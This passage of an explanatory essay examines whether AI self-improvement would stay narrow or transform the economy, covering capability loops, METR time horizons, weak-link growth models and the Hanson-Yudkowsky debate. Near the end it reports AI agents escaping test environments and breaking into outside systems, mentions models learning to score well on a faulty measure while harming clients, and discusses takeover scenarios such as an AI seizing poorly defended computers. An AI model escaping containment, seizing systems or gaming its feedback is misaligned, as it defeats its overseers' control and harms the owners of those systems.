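The wider loops through chips and the economy need an AI system that can do more than write better AI software. To speed up chip research, it has to be good at chip research, and to pay for more chips, it has to do work that customers want. But a system might become extremely good at improving algorithms and only a little better at everything else, in which case its self-improvement would probably not have a transformative effect.

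### How algorithms could speed up while the economy does not

Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating the narrow capabilities that help find better algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. Better algorithms improve both kinds, but only the narrow ones feed back into the search for further algorithmic improvements. This core loop can therefore accelerate regardless of what happens to the broad capabilities.

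Suppose a company's models keep getting better at making training code run faster, and each improvement brings the next one sooner. A hospital that uses the same models to plan treatments also benefits, but perhaps less from each improvement than from the one before. If improvements start to come twice as often and each helps the hospital half as much, the hospital progresses at the same rate as before. Broad capabilities accelerate only if the faster pace of improvement outweighs any fall in how much each one helps with other work.

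In symbols, algorithms accelerate if *d* + *a* × *b* × *c* > 1, as before, except that *c* now measures how much better algorithms raise narrow capabilities alone. Let *k* be the percentage by which 1% better algorithms raise broad capabilities. Let *s* be the percentage by which *k* itself changes when algorithms improve by 1%, so that *s* is negative if the benefit is shrinking. Economists call *s* a superelasticity. Broad capabilities accelerate if

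*d* + *a* × *b* × *c* + *s* > 1.

Suppose everything on the left except *s* adds up to 1.5. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes algorithms improve 41% faster. If *s* is −0.3, each doubling also reduces *k* by 19%, and growth in broad capabilities still speeds up by about 15%. If *s* is −0.7, each doubling reduces *k* by 38%, and growth in broad capabilities slows by 13%. After five doublings in this second case, algorithms would be improving more than five times as fast as at the start, but broad capabilities would be growing only half as fast.

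Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data could make *s* negative. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so bigger models trained in the usual way may be enough to surpass people at improving algorithms. But other practical work may depend on data that AI companies don't have.

On the other hand, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by roughly the same amount each time training compute has grown by a given factor. Cunningham and colleagues therefore guess that the equivalent of *s* for the index is close to zero. This is weak evidence about broad capabilities, because the index combines test scores, and tests are easier to write for work that has a right answer.

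They also call their division of capabilities a strong simplification. They find it plausible that a "narrow" acceleration would include most work whose results are easy to check, such as programming and much of mathematics. That would affect the real economy, but very unevenly.

### Growth spurts

Progress can be just as uneven within AI research, where AI may improve only one of two necessary processes. If the processes have efficiencies *A*₁ and *A*₂, and their computing costs add up, the overall efficiency *A* follows from

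1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

If AI improves only *A*₂, the last term shrinks towards zero, but *A* can never exceed *A*₁.

For example, suppose one process uses 80 units of computing, the other uses 20, and AI can improve only the larger one. If the core loop would have a strength of 2 with AI able to improve both, its actual strength is 2 multiplied by the larger process's share of total computing. That share falls as AI improves the larger process.

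| Times AI has doubled the larger process's efficiency | Total computing needed | Overall efficiency | Larger process's share of the cost | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 units | 1 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 60 units | 1.7 | 67% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 40 units | 2.5 | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 30 units | 3.3 | 33% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 25 units | 4 | 20% | 0.4 |
| No limit | 20 units | 5 | 0% | 0 |

The loop begins well above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, falls to it after two doublings, and then drops below it. Overall efficiency stops accelerating sooner, because each doubling also saves a smaller share of the total than the last. Someone who measured the loop only at the start could easily mistake it for a runaway process.

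The growth spurt is even smaller if the process that AI can improve has limited room for gains, as kernels do. If the larger process already runs at 50% efficiency, it can only drop from 80 units to 40. The total then falls to 60 units at best, and overall efficiency rises by two thirds instead of fivefold.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as in lowering the cost of running a finished model. They expect it to help less with designing new model architectures, where checking an idea takes more resources.

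### Does skill in one field need a whole mind?

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky gave a reason to think that human-level skill in AI would be broad from the beginning. He described each human ability as the final product of many specialised parts of the brain, which pass information to one another like production lines in an economy. He compared a machine with humanlike skill in just one field to a global economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

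He accepted that a machine could beat people at chess in a specialised, inhuman way, as IBM's Deep Blue had done. But he thought work such as biology research was different, because it involves forming new hypotheses, using very abstract ideas and planning far ahead. A machine that could replace a person in a job like that would have to be able to learn many other jobs.

He contrasted this with the future he thought Hanson expected, though he warned that he might be misrepresenting Hanson's view. In that future, many different AI systems each match or beat people in the field their makers built them for, and even have good common sense within it. No single system is more capable overall than a person, but together they may be. A system that was brilliant at AI research would be one specialist among many, and improving it would not make it good at medicine, for example.

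The general-purpose models that companies have built since then fit Yudkowsky's argument better. The same model can write software, prove theorems and explain a medical scan. However, much of this breadth comes from training on an enormous range of human writing. The models didn't become good at research first and then apply that skill elsewhere.

The abilities of today's models are also more uneven than the toaster analogy suggests, like an economy that can make almost anything but makes toasters far better than light bulbs. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine skilled at one job could *learn* others, not that it would already be equally good at them. But nobody can infer a model's skill in one job from its skill in another. Today's models also partly resemble the specialists in the opposing picture, because companies choose certain fields to train their general models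 on most heavily.

### The mathematical results of 2026

The 2026 evidence that AI is good at work other than AI research is much stronger than the evidence about why. A model could improve in two fields because skill in one helps with the other, or because its developers trained it on both.

The most dramatic results have come from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and reports that AI systems and mathematicians resolved 32 of the top 100 within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. These included the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal models.

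In October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. They very roughly estimate that a typical result, which took about three hours of ordinary computing on OpenAI's premium service, cost $100 to $1,000.

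For most of their results, the models had to construct a general argument. Searching for a counterexample, a single case that breaks a rule, resembles the optimisation that models already do well, but counterexamples make up only 21% of OpenAI's results. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that they make up about a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

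This is strong evidence against the narrowest version of containment, in which AI becomes good only at tuning its own code. It is weaker evidence that gains will reach the whole economy, because a computer can check a formal proof just as it can check whether code runs faster, so the same training methods suit both. AI companies have also worked hard on mathematics for its own sake.

Mathematical ability is also not broad in the economists' sense unless it raises output. One of OpenAI's October results was a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis, and Leech and colleagues rate its practical use as "none". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knows of no direct practical implications of any of the October results. He expects some of the ideas to become useful once mathematicians understand them, as has happened with earlier mathematics.

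Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to produce this kind of imbalance. AI might solve old problems in mathematics and find new materials through computational chemistry, while messier and less self-contained work advances slowly.

### What time horizons cover

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

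These are largely software tasks, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. It doesn't mean a model could do 27 hours of a lawyer's or a nurse's work.

Even for software, the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks which take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those which take 30 minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

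The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a forum writer called ErnestScribbler calculated that a consistent error in these times, as large as the usual differences between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into about 12 or 62. The trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves, because the doubling time hardly changed in any version of the analysis.

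Real work inside AI companies appears harder for models than these tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the extrapolated horizons from scores on the capabilities index, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation. But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on the easier and more checkable tasks in METR's original set.

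AI therefore does some parts of AI research well and others badly. A computer can check the results of some of the work, while much of the rest depends on judgement.

### Work that is hard to check

Developers train models on mathematics and code largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training rewards those that succeed. This requires a reliable way to recognise success. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, with the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. A fourth measure, which tests models without tools, showed no speed-up, although Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

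METR has tried to test judgement directly. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments, and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed tests useful, but also that newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, have risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. These statements are hard to reconcile, unless a design can be competent enough to pass and still not be worth using. Models have improved at this work, but they are much further behind people at it than at coding.

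The evidence on research judgement is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chenglei Si and others, in which AI-generated ideas for AI research received high ratings compared with people's. They also cite Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, who found in 2026 that models had weaknesses in both research taste and carrying out the work.

Whether skill at AI research carries over to other work may depend largely on whether the model gets feedback. A model that chooses a poor experiment gets a disappointing result and can try something else, but when it has to judge a proposal that no one has tried, it has no result to learn from. A large research programme has to make such judgements because running every proposal would cost too much.

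The second skill is also harder to measure. Researchers could test the first by giving models a task and measuring how much computing each one needs to make progress by choosing experiments. They might test the second by asking models to pick the better of two untried proposals and comparing the answers with experts' choices. But experts can be wrong and often disagree. Also, with only 50 pairs, a model that was guessing would score 60% or more about one time in ten.

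An AI company whose models are good at choosing experiments can improve its algorithms faster, even if the same models are bad at evaluating a safety proposal, a business plan or a new law. If that happened, the acceleration could be narrow in Cunningham and colleagues' sense.

### How narrow gains could become broad

If AI remains poor at judging ideas in advance, though, people will have to keep choosing research directions, and their decisions could limit the core loop much as the 20-unit process did. A model that learned to make those choices well would probably have a skill useful in many other professions. A very strong loop is therefore less likely to stay narrow than a weak one. This is a more modest version of Yudkowsky's whole-mind argument, and it could still be wrong, because models might get quite far by running many cheap experiments instead of judging ideas in advance. That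 approach works for software but not for drug trials or foreign policy.

AI companies could also extend the gains deliberately, by using their models to build training problems for other fields. The difficulty is deciding what counts as success. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving AI systems, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn that unreliable feedback can steer improvement away from its intended goal, and that errors can build up over repeated rounds. A model trained on a faulty measure of good legal advice might learn to produce advice that scores well but harms the client.

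Cunningham and colleagues suggest a way to avoid some of this work. A system trying only to raise its test scores might discover a much more efficient learning method that needs few examples and lets a model keep learning while people use it. Such a model could learn a job from a few weeks of practice, as a new employee does, rather than from a huge set of marked examples. Better algorithms would then help other work more and more, making *s* positive. If the core loop's side of the condition were 0.9 and *s* were 0.2, broad capabilities would accelerate even while progress in algorithms slowed.

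## How slow tasks limit the effect on the economy

An AI system could become good at many kinds of work and still add little to economic growth if output also depends on work it can't do. A school, for example, needs teachers, classrooms and worksheets. If AI writes unlimited free worksheets, the school saves what it used to spend on them, but it can't teach twice as many children with the same teachers and rooms. The teachers and rooms are weak links, because no number of worksheets can replace them.

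The economist Michael Kremer turned this idea into a theory of economic development in 1993. He named it after the O-rings on the space shuttle *Challenger*. In 1986, these rubber seals became brittle in the cold and leaked, which destroyed the shuttle regardless of how good its engines and computers were.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) argues that weak links may explain why earlier inventions changed the growth rate so little. The US economy has grown at a steady rate of roughly 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included the arrival of electricity, engines and the internet, though Jones allows that growth might have slowed without them. People now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but their productivity has risen far less. Computers do calculations almost instantly, but someone still has to decide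 which ones are worth doing.

### What unlimited software would add

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) adds weak links to a model of the whole economy. In the model, the economy carries out a fixed list of tasks, all of them necessary. Either people or machines can do a task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A task is automated when firms switch from people to machines. An invention adds a new way of doing an old task. Farmers, for example, first tilled soil by hand, then with an ox, and later with a satellite-guided tractor.

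How much the scarce tasks hold back the rest depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, *e*. Whitfill and Wu estimated the same quantity for researchers and computing power. Jones and Tonetti assume that *e* is well below one, so plenty of one task can't fully make up for a shortage of another.

Suppose that machines make one task unlimited while the amount of every other task stays the same. If the task accounts for a share *s* of the economy, output rises by the factor

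(1 − *s*)^(−*e* ÷ (1 − *e*)).

The case where *e* is 0.5 shows where this comes from. Software is about 2% of the US economy. Let *X* be the amount of software, *R* the amount of everything else and *Y* total output, all equal to 1 today. The model then becomes

1/*Y* = 0.02/*X* + 0.98/*R*.

As software becomes unlimited, the first term on the right shrinks to zero and *Y* rises to 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.02, so the economy becomes only 2% bigger. The table gives the result for other shares and other values of *e*, as a multiple of today's output.

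| Share of the economy that becomes unlimited | *e* = 0.2 | *e* = 0.3 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti used 0.3 as their main value of *e* in March 2026 and had lowered it to 0.2 by the summer. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes the published version of Jones's essay. In that version, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which is assumed to be half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by just 19%. This matches the table's figure for *e* = 0.2. If *e* were 0.5, the same change would double output.

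The formula also holds every other task fixed, which means that the people whom AI replaces do no other work. If they all moved to the remaining tasks, and were as good at them as the people already there, output would rise by a further factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). Replacing half of all inputs would then raise output by about 138% instead of 19%. Programmers can't all become nurses or electricians within a year or two, so the real gain would probably start near the lower figure and move towards the higher one as people retrained. For software alone the difference is small, because only 2% of the economy would be moving.

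Computer scientists call a similar limit Amdahl's law. The LessWrong essay *AI's most important number has never been measured* traces it to a 1967 paper about parallel processors. The law caps the gain at one divided by the share of the work that can't be sped up, as in the earlier example of two processes in AI research. The formula above gives the same answer when *e* is 0.5, but for a different reason. In Amdahl's law, the steps can't replace one another at all, and the gain comes from moving the time saved to the slow steps.

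### Evidence that tasks are poor substitutes

The history of computers is a good test of whether *e* is below one. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have bought so much of it that its share of the economy rose as its price fell. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of US business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though chips now have tens of millions of times as many transistors as in the 1970s.

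They also rely on studies of how easily machines in general replace workers. A survey of this research suggests an average of 0.3, and more recent papers give values between 0.4 and 0.7. Those estimates already include some automation, which makes it easier for firms to replace workers with machines, so substitution between the tasks themselves should be even harder.

All of this evidence comes from technologies that could do a limited range of things. AI might behave differently, and the elasticity might also change over time. *AI and Scale* (2026), a paper on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, models firms that adopt computer vision, software that interprets images. In its model, the elasticity of substitution between workers and AI starts above one and later falls below it. This elasticity differs from *e*, which compares one task with another, but it suggests how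 a technology could spread easily at first and run into bottlenecks later.

### Seventy years of automation, measured with ChatGPT

To find out how much automation has contributed to growth, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines had taken over and when. No statistical agency collects this data. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. It listed 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry, all of which people could do in principle, and estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each decade.

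By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. In an average year, firms automated about 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing.

Automating a task adds nothing to productivity at the moment of the switch. A dairy farm buys a milking machine when the machine becomes as cheap as hiring milkers, so it saves nothing in the first year. The gain comes later, because milking machines improve faster than milkers do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in private business, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

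They then calculate what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the old ones. Productivity growth up to 2023, meaning growth in output beyond what extra workers and equipment explain, would have been at least 87% lower. The machines would have become very good at a third of the work, but the other two thirds would have slowed the whole economy.

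These estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's figure, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the paper gives no figure for the lost growth. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. They also have to assume that firms tend to automate the most labour-intensive remaining tasks first. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

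Jones and Tonetti's numbers have also changed between drafts, as they warned they would. In January they put a similar gap between machines and people at 5 points or more for every industry, compared with 3 in March. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, attributes around half of past growth to automation. The general finding, that growth came largely from giving more and more tasks to fast-improving machines, seems much more reliable than the 87% figure.

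### A slow future and a fast one

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the richer economy spends more on research. They simulate this loop under two sets of assumptions. Jones gave the newest figures in a talk in May 2026.

In the first scenario, AI continues the historical pattern of automation. Jones finds that income per person would be about 4% above its present trend by 2040 and 15% above it by 2060. Growth would keep rising, but so slowly that most people would hardly notice.

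In the fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth reaches 7.3% a year by 2030 and 13% by 2040, when income per person is 3.2 times its trend level. In the March version of the paper, growth is lower, at just under 10% in 2040, but income becomes infinite around 2060 unless people must always do some of the essential tasks.

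Long-run growth depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a percent a year. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the slow scenario, these futures look the same for the next 75 years, so we can't tell from present growth rates which one we are heading for.

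The model has its own version of loop strength, which measures how far growth feeds back into more growth. If it is above one, growth explodes even if the population stops growing. In the March paper, it is 0.95 in the slow scenario and 2.06 in the fast one. Growth in the slow scenario would eventually reach 19% a year, but only after a very long time. The fast scenario still needs about 40 years, because the economy has to automate its weak links first.

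### Substitution, speed and robots

One equation from the model helps to show what people disagree about. When the split of income between workers and owners of machines is steady, and leaving aside other sources of productivity growth,

growth in income per person = rate at which people improve + automation rate ÷ (1 − *e*).

The automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. When machines take over a task, workers can concentrate on the tasks that are left, so the economy gets more of what was scarce.

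If people improve by 0.5% a year and *e*, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.2, an automation rate of 2% gives growth of 3%. Raising *e* to 0.5 lifts growth to only 4.5%, but keeping *e* at 0.2 and raising the automation rate to 20% lifts it to 25.5%. The remaining human tasks matter because substitutability is low, but once *e* is clearly below one, its exact value matters much less than how quickly machines take over those tasks.

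In the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of the model but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The blogger argues that *e* stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links, and expects this soon. Jones and Tonetti list work that people will probably still do for decades, such as looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. The blogger thinks AI will beat people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth depends on. Other weak links, such as energy, would remain.

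Under the equation, 30% growth would require machines to take over nearly a quarter of the remaining tasks every year, more than ten times the historical rate. Many of those tasks are physical, so the forecast depends mostly on robots. The blogger argues that robots can now learn roughly as people do, that training them mainly takes money, and that the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering. The blogger bases the forecast's pace on METR's time horizons and claims that the trend extends to physical work.

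That last step is the weakest, because METR's tasks are largely software. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which has taken more than 20 years to develop since a Pentagon-sponsored race in 2005. But the blogger points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end in 2023 at the latest, so they could hardly show a recent change in the range of tasks machines can do. If capable, affordable robots arrive around 2030, the historical automation rate will be a poor guide to the rate after that.

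Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticizes the January draft more broadly. Coey calls the model a reasonable way to measure the past but sees nothing in it that is particularly about AI, and adds that an economist could have assembled its basic parts ten years ago.

In the model, ideas improve every task according to a fixed pattern. Coey expects companies to direct research at the bottlenecks instead, because that research is the most profitable, and this would raise the automation rate. A partial reply is that companies have always had this incentive, so the historical rate already reflects it. To raise the rate further, AI would have to make the directed research more productive, as well as more profitable.

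The model also has only one stock of ideas and doesn't separate AI research from other research, so unlike Davidson and colleagues' network of research fields, it can't represent recursive self-improvement in AI. Coey adds that AI may change how research works by helping scientists combine earlier findings and choose better hypotheses. If so, parameters that fit the past seventy years won't fit the next twenty, which is the Lucas critique applied to growth economics.

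Another suggestion is that the model should include digital workers, which companies could produce by investing in AI. They would relieve the shortage of human labour, the main limit on growth. The model already allows something mathematically similar, since a digital worker is a machine that can do many tasks, but a digital worker might take over a whole range of tasks at once. However, a digital worker without a body can't rewire a building, so the size of the effect again depends on robots.

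Coey's remaining objection is perhaps the most interesting, because it doesn't depend on full automation. In the model, either a person or a machine does each task, and better machines don't make people better at the tasks they still do. But real electricians can repair a fault faster by asking an AI system to diagnose it. Jones and Tonetti chose their figure of 0.5% a year for human improvement by "introspection", guided by the low rates they inferred for the past. If AI raised that figure to 3%, growth would be 2.5 percentage points higher at every stage, and would settle at 3% even if people always had to do some of the work.

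Coey admits that such extensions are far easier to suggest than to build. Davidson and colleagues did build a model with several research fields, and they found that fast enough automation can overcome the bottlenecks. The equation above helps explain this result. A constant automation rate of 20% gives very fast growth at a constant rate. If the automation rate itself keeps rising, growth keeps speeding up, even when *e* is 0.2.

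The two groups of economists disagree less than their headline results imply. Both find that growth explodes if machines take over all tasks, and that unautomated tasks slow it down. Jones and Tonetti base the pace of automation on history, or in their fastest case on the computer industry, while Davidson and colleagues ask what happens if AI removes the bottlenecks sooner. Neither model can establish how fast AI will take over physical and face-to-face work. If AI's gains stay narrow, automation outside software may hardly speed up.

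Experts in general seem to divide along similar lines. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) broke down the differences between experts' forecasts and found that the disagreement was mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would progress.

### What business figures can test

AI has spread widely through the economy without changing most businesses much. A quarter of US businesses use it, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

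The effect on profits is even smaller. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

These figures fit the weak-link view. A firm whose programmers write code twice as fast may still wait just as long for customers to decide. But the figures also fit the view that an explosion will come in the 2030s. They describe the early years of a technology that firms are still learning to use, and the two views disagree about later years.

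The figures also measure AI use, whereas the models depend on how tasks move from people to machines. An employee who asks a chatbot to improve an email is using AI but hasn't handed over a task. Counting firms can also mislead, because large firms adopt first. *AI and Scale* projects that by 2035 computer-vision automation will reach only 23% of firms, but those firms will account for 60% of employment. Profits may miss real gains too, since competition forces firms to pass savings on to their customers. A flat 37% is therefore decent evidence that AI had not transformed most companies by mid-2026, but weak evidence about 2035.

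National productivity figures avoid some of these problems. In February, Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that US productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its 1.4% average over the past decade. His estimate followed a revision that cut the year's job gains from 584,000 to 181,000, while output kept growing at a healthy pace. Brynjolfsson sees the start of an AI take-off, but this is only one year of data, and productivity can jump for other reasons, such as firms becoming reluctant to hire.

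Even 2.7% is far below the "Moore's Law Everywhere" scenario, in which growth starts at 4.7% and is higher by 2025. The economy has not followed that path so far. Jones and Tonetti present the scenario as an extreme, not a forecast, so the gap is evidence against its dates more than against its mechanism.

Other data could test the models more directly. Economists could estimate *e* by tracking how much firms spend on tasks that AI makes cheap. If the price of software work falls sharply and its share of spending also falls, as happened with computers, software is a poor substitute for everything else. They could estimate the automation rate by repeating the ChatGPT exercise every year with evidence from workplaces, counting only the tasks that no longer need a person.

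The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they are paid more. Jones thinks this is because reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks, so automating it makes the rest of the job more valuable. He expects the opposite for drivers, because a machine may take over their whole job. Falling pay in occupations with many different tasks would be a sign that AI was removing the weak links.

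### Why harms may come before benefits

Jones argues that the weak links that slow the benefits of AI may also speed up its harms. Nearly all of an economy's links must improve for it to become much richer, but breaking one can do serious damage. He gives the example of someone who uses an AI system with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

In the earlier equation for software, the harder it is for other things to replace software, the less output rises when software is added and the more it falls when software is lost. With *e* at 0.5, unlimited software adds 2% to output, while an attack that destroyed nine tenths of the software would cut output by about 15%. With *e* at 0.2, unlimited software adds only half a percent, and the same attack would cut output by 73%.

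A real attack would do less harm than these numbers suggest, because businesses keep backups, switch suppliers and go back to paper, and most of the damage would be temporary. AI can also help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do.

Attackers face weak links too. Someone who wants to release a dangerous virus needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill, and even excellent advice from an AI system doesn't supply the equipment. So Jones's asymmetry is probably strongest for attacks carried out entirely on computers, where attackers need the abilities that have improved fastest.

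Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into outside systems. So AI can affect the world outside the laboratory well before its effects show up in economic growth.

If harms can come early, a slow economic transformation is no reason to delay preparing for them. Jones offers a rough calculation of how much to spend. US policy often values preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. That would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year for two decades. He thinks $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of US GDP, is easy to justify. The simple version of the calculation assumes that the money would remove the risk, but nobody knows how to guarantee that.

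## Whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world

Growth models such as Jones and Tonetti's treat the economy as a single unit, so they can't show who would control the gains from AI. Even modest growth could change the balance of power if nearly all of it went to one company. The extreme case is a local explosion, in which one project outgrows the rest of the world. Hanson made his most compact argument against this in 2014, after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*.

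### Hanson's objection to Bostrom

Bostrom imagined a project whose system reaches the level of an ordinary adult, then takes over most of the work of improving itself, and eventually matches all of humanity combined. He thought this would more likely take minutes, months or a few years than decades. He expected any rival projects to be separated by gaps similar to the years between different countries' first nuclear weapons. The first project to finish could then rule the world.

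Hanson agreed that machines would eventually beat people at almost every mental task, and that economic growth might become faster and more uneven. He couldn't see how it would become *that* uneven. His objection has four premises:

1. A project can't take over unless it innovates faster than everyone else combined.
2. Feedback gives a project no lead if it helps outsiders nearly as much.
3. Secrecy stops outsiders from building on a project's discoveries, but it also costs the project revenue that it needs to grow.
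4. Intelligence is a collection of many abilities, so there is no single place to improve it.

"Faster" in the first premise has to mean a higher growth rate. A small project can discover much less each month than the rest of the world and still overtake it eventually, if its abilities grow by a larger percentage. But the rest of the world is already trying hard to innovate, so anyone who expects one team to keep growing faster has to explain how. A project could also overtake the world by stealing. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a later version of the argument, in which Hanson allows for a system that is better than the rest of the world at either theft or innovation.

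AI companies partly avoid the conflict between secrecy and revenue by keeping a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, on their own computers and selling only its answers. But the customers can include engineers at rival companies, who may use the answers to build competing models, so some of the gain from using AI to improve AI goes to outsiders too.

Hanson supported his last premise with an analogy. Someone in the year 1000 who heard that "industry" was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry by himself. Industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Hanson likewise expected a broadly capable AI system to need thousands of good modules, far more than could be produced by a project as large as those that built the first nuclear weapons.

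This premise now looks weak. Training one large neural network improves thousands of abilities at once, without a separate module for each, so in that sense there is a place to improve intelligence. However, every major AI company knows where it is, so Hanson's second premise may be enough to support his conclusion.

The version that Muehlhauser quotes lists fifteen reasons for doubt. For example, Hanson wrote that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference over sixty years of research, that better algorithms seemed to depend on better hardware, and that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture. Muehlhauser agreed with a reader who complained that the works Hanson cites are much less conclusive than his assertions.

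### What makes a lead large or small

Three days after posting *Engelbart as UberTool?* (2008), Hanson suggested a more general way to think about how far one team can pull ahead. Several firms compete to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and the question is how far ahead the best one will finish. He listed fifteen factors, of which these seem the most relevant to AI:

- **Lumpy designs** widen a lead. If quality depends on a few crucial choices, one firm may get them all right while the others get them wrong. If it depends on thousands of small choices, good and bad luck tend to cancel out.
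- **Cumulative advantage** widens a lead, because past wins help a firm to win again.
- **Leaks** narrow a lead, because competitors copy the best design. Shared standards help them to understand and use what leaks.
- **Dependence on other firms** narrows a lead, because a winner that buys parts from others passes some of its gains on to them.
- **Law** can do either. Some rules stop firms from sharing information, and antitrust rules stop one firm from winning too much.

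Hanson used these factors to explain why past transitions differed so much. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but the first farmers and industrialists gained a much smaller advantage over everyone else. He attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily.

Yudkowsky accepted the list and added several factors. Competitors with very different designs will differ more in performance, and those with different values will share less. He also pointed out that many people can use the same good idea, whereas an AI that seized the world's poorly defended computers could then defend them against other AIs.

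He expected larger gaps between projects in AI than in other technologies because he thought AI depended more on insight. In Hanson's terms, this would make AI a lumpy design, whereas Hanson expected many small improvements. They therefore disagreed about how large a lead one project could gain, as well as how quickly others could copy its advances.

### Why gains might stay where they arise

In 2008 nearly every AI project had its own kind of system. Yudkowsky noted that a programmer building a chess program could obtain records of past games, but couldn't buy ready-made chess understanding and plug it in. He expected this to remain true of far more advanced systems. Even two copies of the same program, each seeing an apple for the first time, would form their own concepts of it, and their later thoughts would in effect be in different languages.

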